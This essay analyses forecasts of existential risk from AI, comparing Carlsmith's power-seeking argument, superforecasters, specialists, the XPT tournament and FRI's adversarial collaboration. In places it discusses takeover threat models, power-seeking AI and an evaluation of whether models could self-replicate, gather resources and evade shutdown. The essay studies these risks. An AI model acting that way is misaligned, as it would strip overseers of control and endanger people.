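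Specialists whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review the same report also disagreed about this step. One sceptic gave Amazon as an example of a powerful agent that is not very well aligned with human objectives but that competition and the law keep in check. He expected similar forces to restrain AI. He also considered the objection that an APS system, unlike Amazon, might be much smarter than everyone else.

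In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thought correction unlikely because an AI's abilities can jump as its thinking improves. For example, a system that gets 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine doesn't have 90% of a nanomachine's effect. If dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, few systems will be strong enough to do enormous damage and still weak enough for people to stop. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and then improved over the years. He was more persuaded by Soares's example that a million hours of work by six-year-olds cannot replace 100,000 hours by trained software engineers.

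Faster AI progress alone would do little to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, if it arrives this century. But the superforecasters already gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070. Even if they became certain of it, their overall probability would rise by only a quarter, unless they also changed their minds about containment.

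### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of Carlsmith's method think its structure makes the risk look small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI is likely to kill everyone, named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. It occurs when someone divides an event into stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them, getting a low result largely because there are many stages. Six stages at 90% each give 53%, and six at 80% give 26%.

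Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one takes the earlier premises as given, but this is hard to do. A forecaster judging the fifth premise must imagine a world where safe systems have proved hard to build, unsafe ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and precautions have failed at least once. AI systems in that world may also be more capable than the forecaster expected. Anyone who pictures the present world instead will probably give too low a figure. People also hesitate to give a single premise 95% or 99% because such a figure feels overconfident, even when the earlier premises make that premise very likely.

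A third problem is that disaster might come by a route that the premises leave out. Soares mentioned systems that someone deploys by accident, though nobody finds them attractive to deploy. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, thought it encouraged readers to ask whether a particular system would take over. He preferred to ask how humanity could reach a position in which no company or government would ever deploy a system that would take over. Reaching that position might require many things to go right, so dividing the problem this way could make survival look improbable. Carlsmith agreed that reaching it was important, but he thought asking more broadly how to secure a good future would bring in too many other matters, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

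The number of stages does not explain Carlsmith's own estimate, though, because he still gets about 5% from a shorter version in his appendix that has three premises. Soares disagreed with him about the premises themselves, giving the same three 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether the product of the probabilities they gave to the premises differed from the overall figure they would have given directly. For some, the two differed a lot. One AI expert's probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but the expert put the overall risk at 15%. For another, the product was 0.007% and the direct answer was 5%. For a superforecaster without AI expertise, the product was higher than the direct answer, at 16% compared with 12%.

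It is tempting to read the gap between the panel's 0.2% and its 1% as the fallacy at work. But medians need not multiply together even when every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Imagine three people judging two premises:

| | First premise | Second premise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Forecaster B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Forecaster C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |

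The medians for the two premises multiply to 4%, but the median forecaster gives a 20% chance that both are true. In this case, the product of the medians is five times too low even though nobody has made a mistake.

Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the six premises can give an unreliable measure of their view of the whole argument. When they answered alone in the first round, in September 2022, the product was about 0.9%, but their median direct answer was only 0.3%. By May 2023 the product had fallen to 0.2%, while the direct answer had risen to 1%. The direct answer is the better summary of what they believed, and it suggests that they became more worried. Discussion or eight months of news may have changed their minds, and the final figures also include people who had not taken part in the first round.

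### Why AGI looked less likely than an APS system

The superforecasters also answered questions very close to the three propositions in the Future Fund's contest. They gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 through loss of control, given that AGI arrived by 2070, at 6%, just under the fund's lower threshold for a prize.

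The superforecasters gave the first premise an 80% chance but gave AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. Both estimates can hold because an APS system only needs to beat the best humans at some powerful set of tasks, and the premise requires only that someone could afford to build one. An AI that plans well and outperforms every human hacker might qualify even if it couldn't run a restaurant. A definition of AGI like the Future Fund's, which covers human jobs in general, is harder to meet. If every AGI would also count as an APS system, the superforecasters' answers imply a 40% chance that the world in 2070 can build APS systems but does not have AGI. Carlsmith accepted that the two figures were compatible, but he left open whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

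Other superforecasters gave quite different answers on AGI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the XPT superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2070 as 13%, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. The tournament's superforecasters also gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, but they defined that term differently. AGI forecasts are therefore hard to interpret without their definitions.

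### Superforecasters and specialists on the same report

Twelve specialists published reviews with probabilities, most of them before the superforecasters' results came out. They included philosophers, AI safety researchers and an academic computer scientist. Open Philanthropy chose them for their comments on the report, so they are not a fair sample of any profession. But they answered almost the same questions as the superforecasters, so the groups can be compared premise by premise. The table gives medians calculated from the individual answers. The superforecasters' figures are from September 2022, before they conferred. The specialists' figures leave out Soares because he used the shorter version of the argument.

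| Premise | Superforecasters with AI expertise (10) | Superforecasters without it (11) | Specialists (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| Strong incentives | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 65% | 40% | 58% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 14% | 40% | 65% |
| Humanity loses power | 14% | 10% | 50% |
| The loss is a catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 85% |
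| Overall risk, answered directly | 0.15% | 0.2% to 0.5% | 2% |

The figure for the superforecasters without AI expertise is a range because three answers were not single numbers, including "20% or around 0%". AI expertise seems to have made little difference to estimates of the overall risk. Three of the ten superforecasters with AI expertise put it at 5% or more, as did at least two of the other eleven. Both subgroups had low totals, but their estimates for individual premises differed. Those with AI expertise thought that safe systems would be harder to build, but they were less inclined to expect trillion-dollar failures and much less likely to call humanity's loss of power a catastrophe. With ten or eleven people in each subgroup, a few unusual readings of a premise can change its median substantially.

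The specialists' estimates were close to the superforecasters' on the first three premises and close to Carlsmith's on damage and loss of power. Their median estimate of the overall risk was 2%, or about 2.8% with Soares included, which was still below Carlsmith's 5%.

Estimates varied so widely around that median that a funder who consulted only one specialist could have received almost any answer. Soares put the risk above 77%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected APS systems by about 2030, put it at 65%. Lifland said 30%. Ben Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner were at 0.4% and 0.5%, lower than the superforecasters' eventual 1%. The lowest estimate, 0.00002%, came from David Thorstad, the philosopher who later asked Open Philanthropy for outside judges. He gave only a 0.1% chance to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build, and he wanted a better argument that AI systems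 with many different goals would all seek power. His later paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, sets out five challenges to mathematical results offered in support of that idea.

Forecasters chosen for their records can also give high estimates. Samotsvety, a team that recruits forecasters with strong public records, some of them superforecasters, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several meetings. Eleven of its members put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070, at 38%. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave 6%, though their question covered only loss of control and ran to 2200. Lifland, who helped found Samotsvety, acknowledged that it had recruited some members through social connections and so leaned towards effective altruism. The five of the eleven who had not been heavily involved in that movement before joining gave 23%.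 Recruitment may explain part of the difference, but even 23% is almost four times Good Judgment's figure.

### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith lowered his estimate a little. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much, and without arguments he found convincing, he was unsure how much to defer to their numbers, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less well established. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered AI less dangerous than he did.

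Carlsmith was particularly reluctant to defer on the last premise, because whether it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to take power permanently is largely an ethical question. A record of predicting elections and oil prices doesn't show that someone is good at answering such questions. Aschenbrenner's review suggested that the systems might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones. Christian Tarsney, another reviewer, thought it plausible that humans ought to have given them power already. But most of the disagreement remains without this premise. The probabilities of the first five premises multiply to 5.4% on Carlsmith's figures and 0.5% on the superforecasters'. That tenfold difference is about what will happen rather than how bad it would be.

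His reasons for updating at all came from the rules of probability. If a panel that was more worried than he was would have made him more confident, then a less worried panel has to make him less confident. How much less depends on what he expected. Suppose that he had started at 10% and had thought it 80% likely that the superforecasters would come in below him. If a higher answer would have moved him to 14%, a lower one should move him to 9%, because

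0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 9% = 10%.

Carlsmith had not forecast the result, but he thought he would have considered a lower answer more likely, which is a reason to change his view only slightly. Investors and academic economists also generally seemed to consider explosive growth from AI less likely than he did. Together with the result, this made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

He acknowledged that much of the disagreement may be about how much weight each consideration deserves, which is hard to argue about in writing and may be where good forecasters have their greatest advantage. If so, their numbers could contain information that their written reviews leave out, and finding the reviews unpersuasive would be a weaker reason to set the numbers aside.

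## How far apart were superforecasters and experts after four months of debate?

After four months of debate in the XPT, the AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The XPT put superforecasters and domain experts on the same teams and paid them for good arguments. The superforecasters and specialists who reviewed Carlsmith's report worked separately, so neither group had to respond to the other's arguments.

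### The participants

The organisers advertised for experts, including on the Effective Altruism Forum. They received more than 500 expressions of interest and offered places to the people they considered best qualified, according to a passage from the journal paper quoted in *Deep Analysis*. The AI model Claude wrote that document, an unverified comparison of two versions of the XPT paper.

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses these numbers, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI, which is impossible if there were only 80.

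The experts came from several fields, and only the AI specialists counted as domain experts on questions about AI. The medians for AI experts therefore come from 29 or 30 people, and a few different recruits could have shifted them noticeably. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. His account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, where the blog's author, Scott Alexander, wonders whether some of the "AI experts" were people who make robot arms.

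### Four stages and three kinds of reward

The tournament had 59 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2050 or 2100. Participants first answered alone, then joined online teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated the questions again and gave new individual forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts one last time in the fourth stage, and forecasting closed on 31 October 2022. Teams also wrote summaries of their members' main arguments.

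This order gave each group time to work out its own case before meeting the other. It also meant that people spent several weeks among colleagues who were likely to agree with them, which may have made them harder to persuade.

The debate did not cover catastrophes from engineered and natural pathogens. FRI's funders worried that discussing them might give someone dangerous ideas (an information hazard), so the organisers asked about them only in separate surveys, and those forecasts did not go through the four stages.

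*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper proposing a new generation of tournaments, explains why the usual rewards would not have been enough. An ordinary tournament can track early signs of a disaster, such as rising tension between great powers, but long-term debates tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims. The XPT accordingly offered money for different things:

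- For questions that would resolve soon, it rewarded accuracy.
- For questions about years after 2030, it rewarded people for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say.
- It also gave prizes for written reasoning that persuaded others and made their forecasts more accurate.

The payments for long-run questions did not depend on whether extinction happened, although readers of Alexander's blog suspected that forecasters might have underestimated its probability because nobody could collect a prize afterwards. The payments did have a weakness as a test of persuasion, because participants could earn money by changing someone else's mind about 2100 but earned nothing directly by changing their own.

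### The forecasts for 2100

The table gives each group's median forecast for catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left). Alexander points out that even the Black Death might not count as a catastrophe, because it killed about 20% of humanity over decades. The expert medians come from AI specialists in the rows on AI, nuclear specialists in the row on nuclear war, and domain experts generally in the rows on any cause.

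| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The superforecasters and AI experts seem to have disagreed far more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, killing a tenth of humanity, than about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that, if the catastrophe happened, the superforecasters would put the chance of extinction at roughly 18% and the AI experts at 25%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the ratio of two medians need not match any person's view.

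The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than AI's, but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Alexander suggests this is because AI could hunt down survivors, whereas a nuclear war would leave people alive in bunkers and on remote islands. Many XPT teams thought hunting down survivors would be hard even for AI. In the teams' summaries, one of the main arguments for a low forecast was that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from using resources to kill them.

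The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in percentage points, superforecasters and experts were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Their estimates of extinction risk differed by 2.6 points for AI and 0.5 points for nuclear war. As a ratio, though, the gap was almost as wide on nuclear war as on AI. The difference in percentage points matters more to a funder estimating how many lives a project might save, but the ratios show that the experts' pessimism extended well beyond AI.

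In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants for "the probability of human extinction", assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among the people who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. FRI compared these figures with the same people's medians for extinction caused by AI, which were 0.225% and 2%, and took the increase as a sign that views about AGI's arrival mattered. However, the follow-up question did not limit the cause to AI. The 1% and 6% also match the two groups' medians for extinction from any cause with no assumption about AGI, so some of the apparent rise may come from the wording.

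Participants gave higher answers when the same question ran to 2200. The superforecasters said 3% and the experts 7%, a little more than twice as high. If the superforecasters took the question to be about AI, many of them thought that AGI could be dangerous but that the danger would take longer to appear.

### Where the groups agreed

Both groups thought AGI likely by 2100, though the experts were a little more confident. They gave nearly the same forecasts for how well AI would do by 2030 on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. On 45 shorter-run indicators, FRI found surprisingly high agreement between the participants most and least worried about AI.

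The groups also largely agreed on questions outside AI that had a long record to work from, such as how much the planet would warm and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Based on history alone, Alexander estimates about a 20% chance of another great natural plague by 2100. The experts gave 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and he considers both reasonable given modern medicine. The groups disagreed mainly about events that had never happened.

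The two groups also gave similar advice about how to allocate money and researchers' time. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk and, separately, the time of 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these dangers. AI again came first, except among superforecasters after the tournament, who gave more to nuclear war. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded compared with other dangers, even though they did not consider it the most likely catastrophe.

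### Effective altruists among the experts

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists tend to take AI risk seriously, so the experts' median estimate of that risk may be higher than the median across their professions.

Meetup attendance could have biased the experts' median estimate substantially. Out of every 100 experts, 42 had attended a meetup. If all 42 gave estimates above the median, only eight of the other 58 would be above it, and the median would be higher than the estimates of 86% of the experts who had not attended. The possible bias is much smaller for superforecasters, of whom nine in 100 had attended. Even if all nine were above the median, it would be higher than the estimates of only 55% of the others. These are the most extreme cases, and there would be no bias if attendance were unrelated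 to people's estimates. The 42% also covers experts in every field, so the share among AI experts may have been different.

Attending a meetup does not show that someone's estimate is wrong. A person who studies human extinction has professional reasons to go, and some people presumably joined the movement because the evidence had already convinced them. Excluding attendees would also remove some of the people who knew the arguments best.

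The nuclear forecasts are some evidence that the influence of effective altruism doesn't fully explain the experts' pessimism. Toby Ord, who is closely associated with the movement, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century. A commenter on FRI's announcement was surprised that the XPT's nuclear experts gave 0.55% for extinction alone, which should be less likely than existential catastrophe in general. If the experts had simply absorbed the movement's views, their figure would probably have been lower. Something else seems to have made them pessimistic, perhaps the habit of studying how things go wrong.

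### Half the experts left

The tournament took a lot of time, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In total, 39 experts and 72 superforecasters completed all four stages. A commenter suggested that more experts dropped out because superforecasters already think of themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, while for most experts it is a strange way to spend four months. The experts who signed up and stayed may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. The commenter proposed testing this by recruiting academics who work on unrelated subjects and checking whether those who agreed to take part also gave high estimates.

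Dropout probably distorted the published medians less than these rates suggest, because FRI kept forecasts from people who left. Its median for extinction by AI includes 88 superforecasters, at least 16 of whom did not finish. But experts who quit after the first stage had made their forecasts before any debate, and including those forecasts makes the group seem to have changed its mind less than the people who stayed did. FRI partly addresses this by reporting that even among the most active participants, few changed their minds.

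The more serious damage was probably to the debate itself. The two groups were nearly equal in size at the start, but by the end there were almost two superforecasters for every expert. The remaining superforecasters had fewer chances to hear from experts, and the experts had more people to persuade.

### The Unjournal's criticisms

The Unjournal (2024), which arranges public evaluations of research, published two of FRI's report. According to *Deep Analysis*, the evaluators asked whether FRI had chosen its experts reasonably and adequately considered dropout. They also criticised the lack of training for participants. Training might have helped experts in particular, since few of them regularly have to decide between probabilities of 0.1% and 1%.

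The evaluators thought that FRI had not chosen suitable methods for combining forecasts, estimated dependence or done any formal statistical inference, and that its confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly. FRI calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling its own participants and measuring how much the median varied. For extinction by 2100, the top of the superforecasters' interval was only about twice the bottom. That range shows how precisely FRI had measured the median of people like these, rather than how unsure each person was, which might be by a factor of a hundred. Resampling people one at a time also treats them as independent, although teammates had read the same arguments and each other's forecasts. These problems make the intervals look too reassuring, but they give little reason to think that the gap between the groups was an accident of sampling.

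The evaluators also asked whether participants had anchored on, or stayed too close to, the earlier forecasts that the organisers showed them. One reader counted seven earlier estimates of AI risk in the background material, four of which were exactly 5%. An equal pull towards 5% would have made the two groups look more alike than they were. Anchoring could have created part of the gap only if the experts were more easily influenced than the superforecasters. That is possible, but nobody tested it on the tournament's participants. In a separate survey, FRI found that the wording of such questions greatly affects the public's answers.

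In a comment on FRI's announcement, The Unjournal noted that the journal version left out several of the major suggestions, including the request for more statistical inference.

### Why so few minds changed

The median superforecaster would have had to multiply the odds of extinction by eight to move from 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%. Three pieces of evidence, each strong enough to double the odds, would have been enough. An expert would have needed equally strong evidence in the other direction. An ideal reasoner would also treat the other group's disagreement as some evidence, since that group might know something the reasoner does not.

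Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement is less puzzling if people sought evidence for what they already believed. Someone who forecasts next year's AI test scores may soon be embarrassed, which encourages care, but people forecasting for 2100 don't expect to face that embarrassment. In support of this, the paper reports that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

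The second finding is more informative, because it shows worried participants making a mistake that could be checked. The first need not reflect a mistake, since somebody who believes that AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses humans has no reason to give unusual forecasts for 2024. Both findings are about people on one side of the dispute, and the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so neither side could claim a better short-run record.

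Alexander blames a lack of exposure to the arguments. He writes that many participants had hardly encountered the case for AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussing it among a dozen other questions was probably too little for even a clever person to absorb it. McCluskey's experience fits this. The organisers asked everyone to work on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more, but he would have preferred to spend the time on a few key disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality. This person began to think the problem might be solvable after McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl,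 a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning. But McCluskey suspected they had other objections that the two never got round to discussing.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) provides some support for Alexander's view. In this survey, the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This does not show that learning about the subject causes concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report is evidence against Alexander, since its superforecasters concentrated on a single argument for AI takeover and still ended at 1%. Lack of exposure also does not explain why participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. A person's general outlook seems to have affected all three estimates.

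Alexander was more willing to change his mind than most participants. After reading the results, he lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction by AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%, which was still several times the AI experts' median.

Participants who commented on FRI's announcement described a tournament with little debate. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for a response, by which time they no longer remembered the details clearly. To this participant, other people's notes seemed hastily written and took effort to read. Another had often changed their mind in conversation, but doubted they had ever done so in a comment thread where people reply days apart. Throughout the tournament, this person wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. A third suspected that strong team identities had made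 people stubborn.

These accounts come from only a few volunteers, but they fit the dropout figures and explain why neither side moved much without assuming that either was unreasonable. They also limit what a funder can conclude from the result, because four months of slow written exchanges spread over dozens of questions may have little in common with a few days of concentrated argument about AI. FRI's later adversarial collaboration, which concentrated on AI, was a better test of whether the disagreement would persist after close discussion.

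In a traditional Delphi process, a method for gathering expert opinion, participants stay anonymous and a coordinator controls what they see of each other's answers. The XPT let people identify themselves after the first stage and showed them each other's forecasts earlier than many Delphi processes do. In a passage quoted in *Deep Analysis*, Karger and colleagues say this "may have been a mistake", because people find it easier to change their minds in private than after committing themselves in public. But anonymity might have helped less than they hope, since one participant already knew their teammates only as about a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames" and felt this was partly why it had been hard to engage with them.

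## What lay behind the disagreement about AI risk?

Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023 focused mainly on the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The 22 participants spent eight weeks looking for the cruxes of their disagreement.

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT. Nine of them were superforecasters and two domain experts. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and FRI expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. They summarised each other's views and then suggested possible cruxes. Between calls they argued on an online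 forum. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. FRI paid for up to ten hours a week, and it gave the sceptics extra reading and three question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so the study cannot show how far apart superforecasters and experts are in general. The concerned group's median was initially 250 times the sceptics', whereas the gap in the XPT was eightfold. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended the first members of the concerned group. FRI found the rest by searching more widely among AI researchers and the effective altruism community. Several members of the concerned group had strong forecasting records, so the sceptics were not the only skilled forecasters. The sceptics had already spent months in the XPT, so FRI may have selected people whom arguments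 for AI risk rarely persuade.

### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the participants' explanations suggest that little of this was due to persuasion. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth moved some probability from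 catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and so may have been no less worried than before. The sixth gave no reason.

Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median forecast rose but the mean fell, so it would be misleading to say the group became more worried.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also tend to end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars said their project had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together that showed when each side's theory held, but FRI's participants could not run a comparable experiment on the year 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published FRI's work in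 the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the original report's subtitle had referred to its "potential and pitfalls".

### Did the groups understand each other?

FRI considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first, which Scott Alexander had suggested after the XPT, was that the two sides had not properly absorbed each other's arguments. To test this, FRI asked everyone at the end to name the three best arguments on each side, then compared the arguments people named for their own side with those their opponents named for it.

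Each group correctly identified arguments made by the other. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The concerned group attributed all three arguments to them. Sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group thought that AI was progressing fast, that nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe, and that competition would make developers careless. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied with the sceptics and three were not.

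Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because their list of the concerned group's summaries has no separate entry for two of the sceptics' arguments, though individual comments touched on both. These were that 2100 is too soon for AI to be so dangerous and that there is little reason to expect AI to want to harm large numbers of people. They would have been the most useful arguments to check, since the speed of AI progress and the goals of AI systems turned out to be central to the disagreement. FRI also did not ask participants whether they thought the other side had understood them, and some said without being asked that it hadn't.

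Still, sceptics who had spent 80 hours on the subject ended at 0.12%, so a lack of time with the arguments does not convincingly explain their scepticism.

### How to measure a crux

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should agree more once they know what has happened. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline in 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For every question, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and what their credence in catastrophe would be if the answer was yes. FRI then calculated what that credence would have to be if the answer was no.

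Even a question relevant to AI is useless as a crux if its answer would not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the data and code for the study, includes a participant with the alias Eve, who put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. Eve gave a 15% chance to a set of damaging cyberattacks, most of them using AI, but would have stayed at 3% on catastrophe whether or not the attacks happened.

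FRI's first measure, value of information, is how much someone expects the answer to change their credence. The size of a change from credence *q* to credence *p* is

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)).

This is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Apart from using logarithms to base 10, it is the same expression that gave a funder's gain from moving its budget. FRI preferred it to a plain difference because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. If *c* is the chance of a yes, then

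value of information = *c* × *D*(credence if yes, credence now) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(credence if no, credence now).

Suppose a concerned participant has a credence of 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would be good news and lower the credence to 6.2%, while a no would raise it to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The change after a yes has a size of 0.0536 and the change after a no has a size of 0.0025, so the value of information is

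0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127.

That number is hard to interpret by itself, so FRI compares it with the most the participant could learn. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would move the participant's forecast to 100% or 0%. The oracle's value is 0.25 × 0.602 + 0.75 × 0.125 ≈ 0.244, so the crux has about 5.2% of the oracle's value.

Even when FRI picked the single most informative question for each person, the median value was only 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. The sceptics' maximum is much smaller, however, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is already nearly sure of the answer. Learning it for certain would be worth only 0.0034 to them. Picking each person's best question out of dozens also overstates how informative the questions are, since some quick guesses will look informative by chance.

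The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much less two people can expect to disagree after learning the answer. The disagreement between credences *a* and *b* is *D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*b*, *a*), and

value of discrimination = disagreement now − [*c* × disagreement if yes + (1 − *c*) × disagreement if no].

The two people may also disagree about *c*, so FRI combines their estimates using the geometric mean of the odds. A positive result means the crux is convergent and should bring the pair closer together, while a negative result means it is divergent and should drive them further apart.

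Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of an almost perfect convergent crux. Alice puts the chance of extinction by AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise. But Alice thinks there is a 1% chance of such growth, and Bob thinks there is a 44% chance. Their whole disagreement about extinction comes from this difference, so it will almost disappear in 2030, when they know whether the growth happened.

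### What each group wanted to know

None of the real questions came close to this. The table gives group medians for some of the most informative questions, plus one that turned out to be uninformative. The last two columns show each question's value of information as a share of the maximum.

| By 2030 | Chance of a yes, concerned | Chance of a yes, sceptics | Value to concerned | Value to sceptics |
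|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| At least two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
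| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. If the ones named in the study became much less worried, the median concerned participant's credence would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so he or she saw no obvious reason to follow them if they changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly took a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that new evidence had appeared. Participants may instead have been simply deferring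 to their peers, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

Economic growth mattered less than FRI had expected. Many participants did not connect 4% growth with AI, since the United States had grown that fast during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Much faster growth mattered more but didn't help the groups agree. FRI asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that AI was dangerously powerful, while others thought it would mean people had managed to control powerful AI.

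### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The most promising convergent crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make effective plans to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. FRI asked the question in two versions, and one or the other was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. No other question was the best for more than seven pairs.

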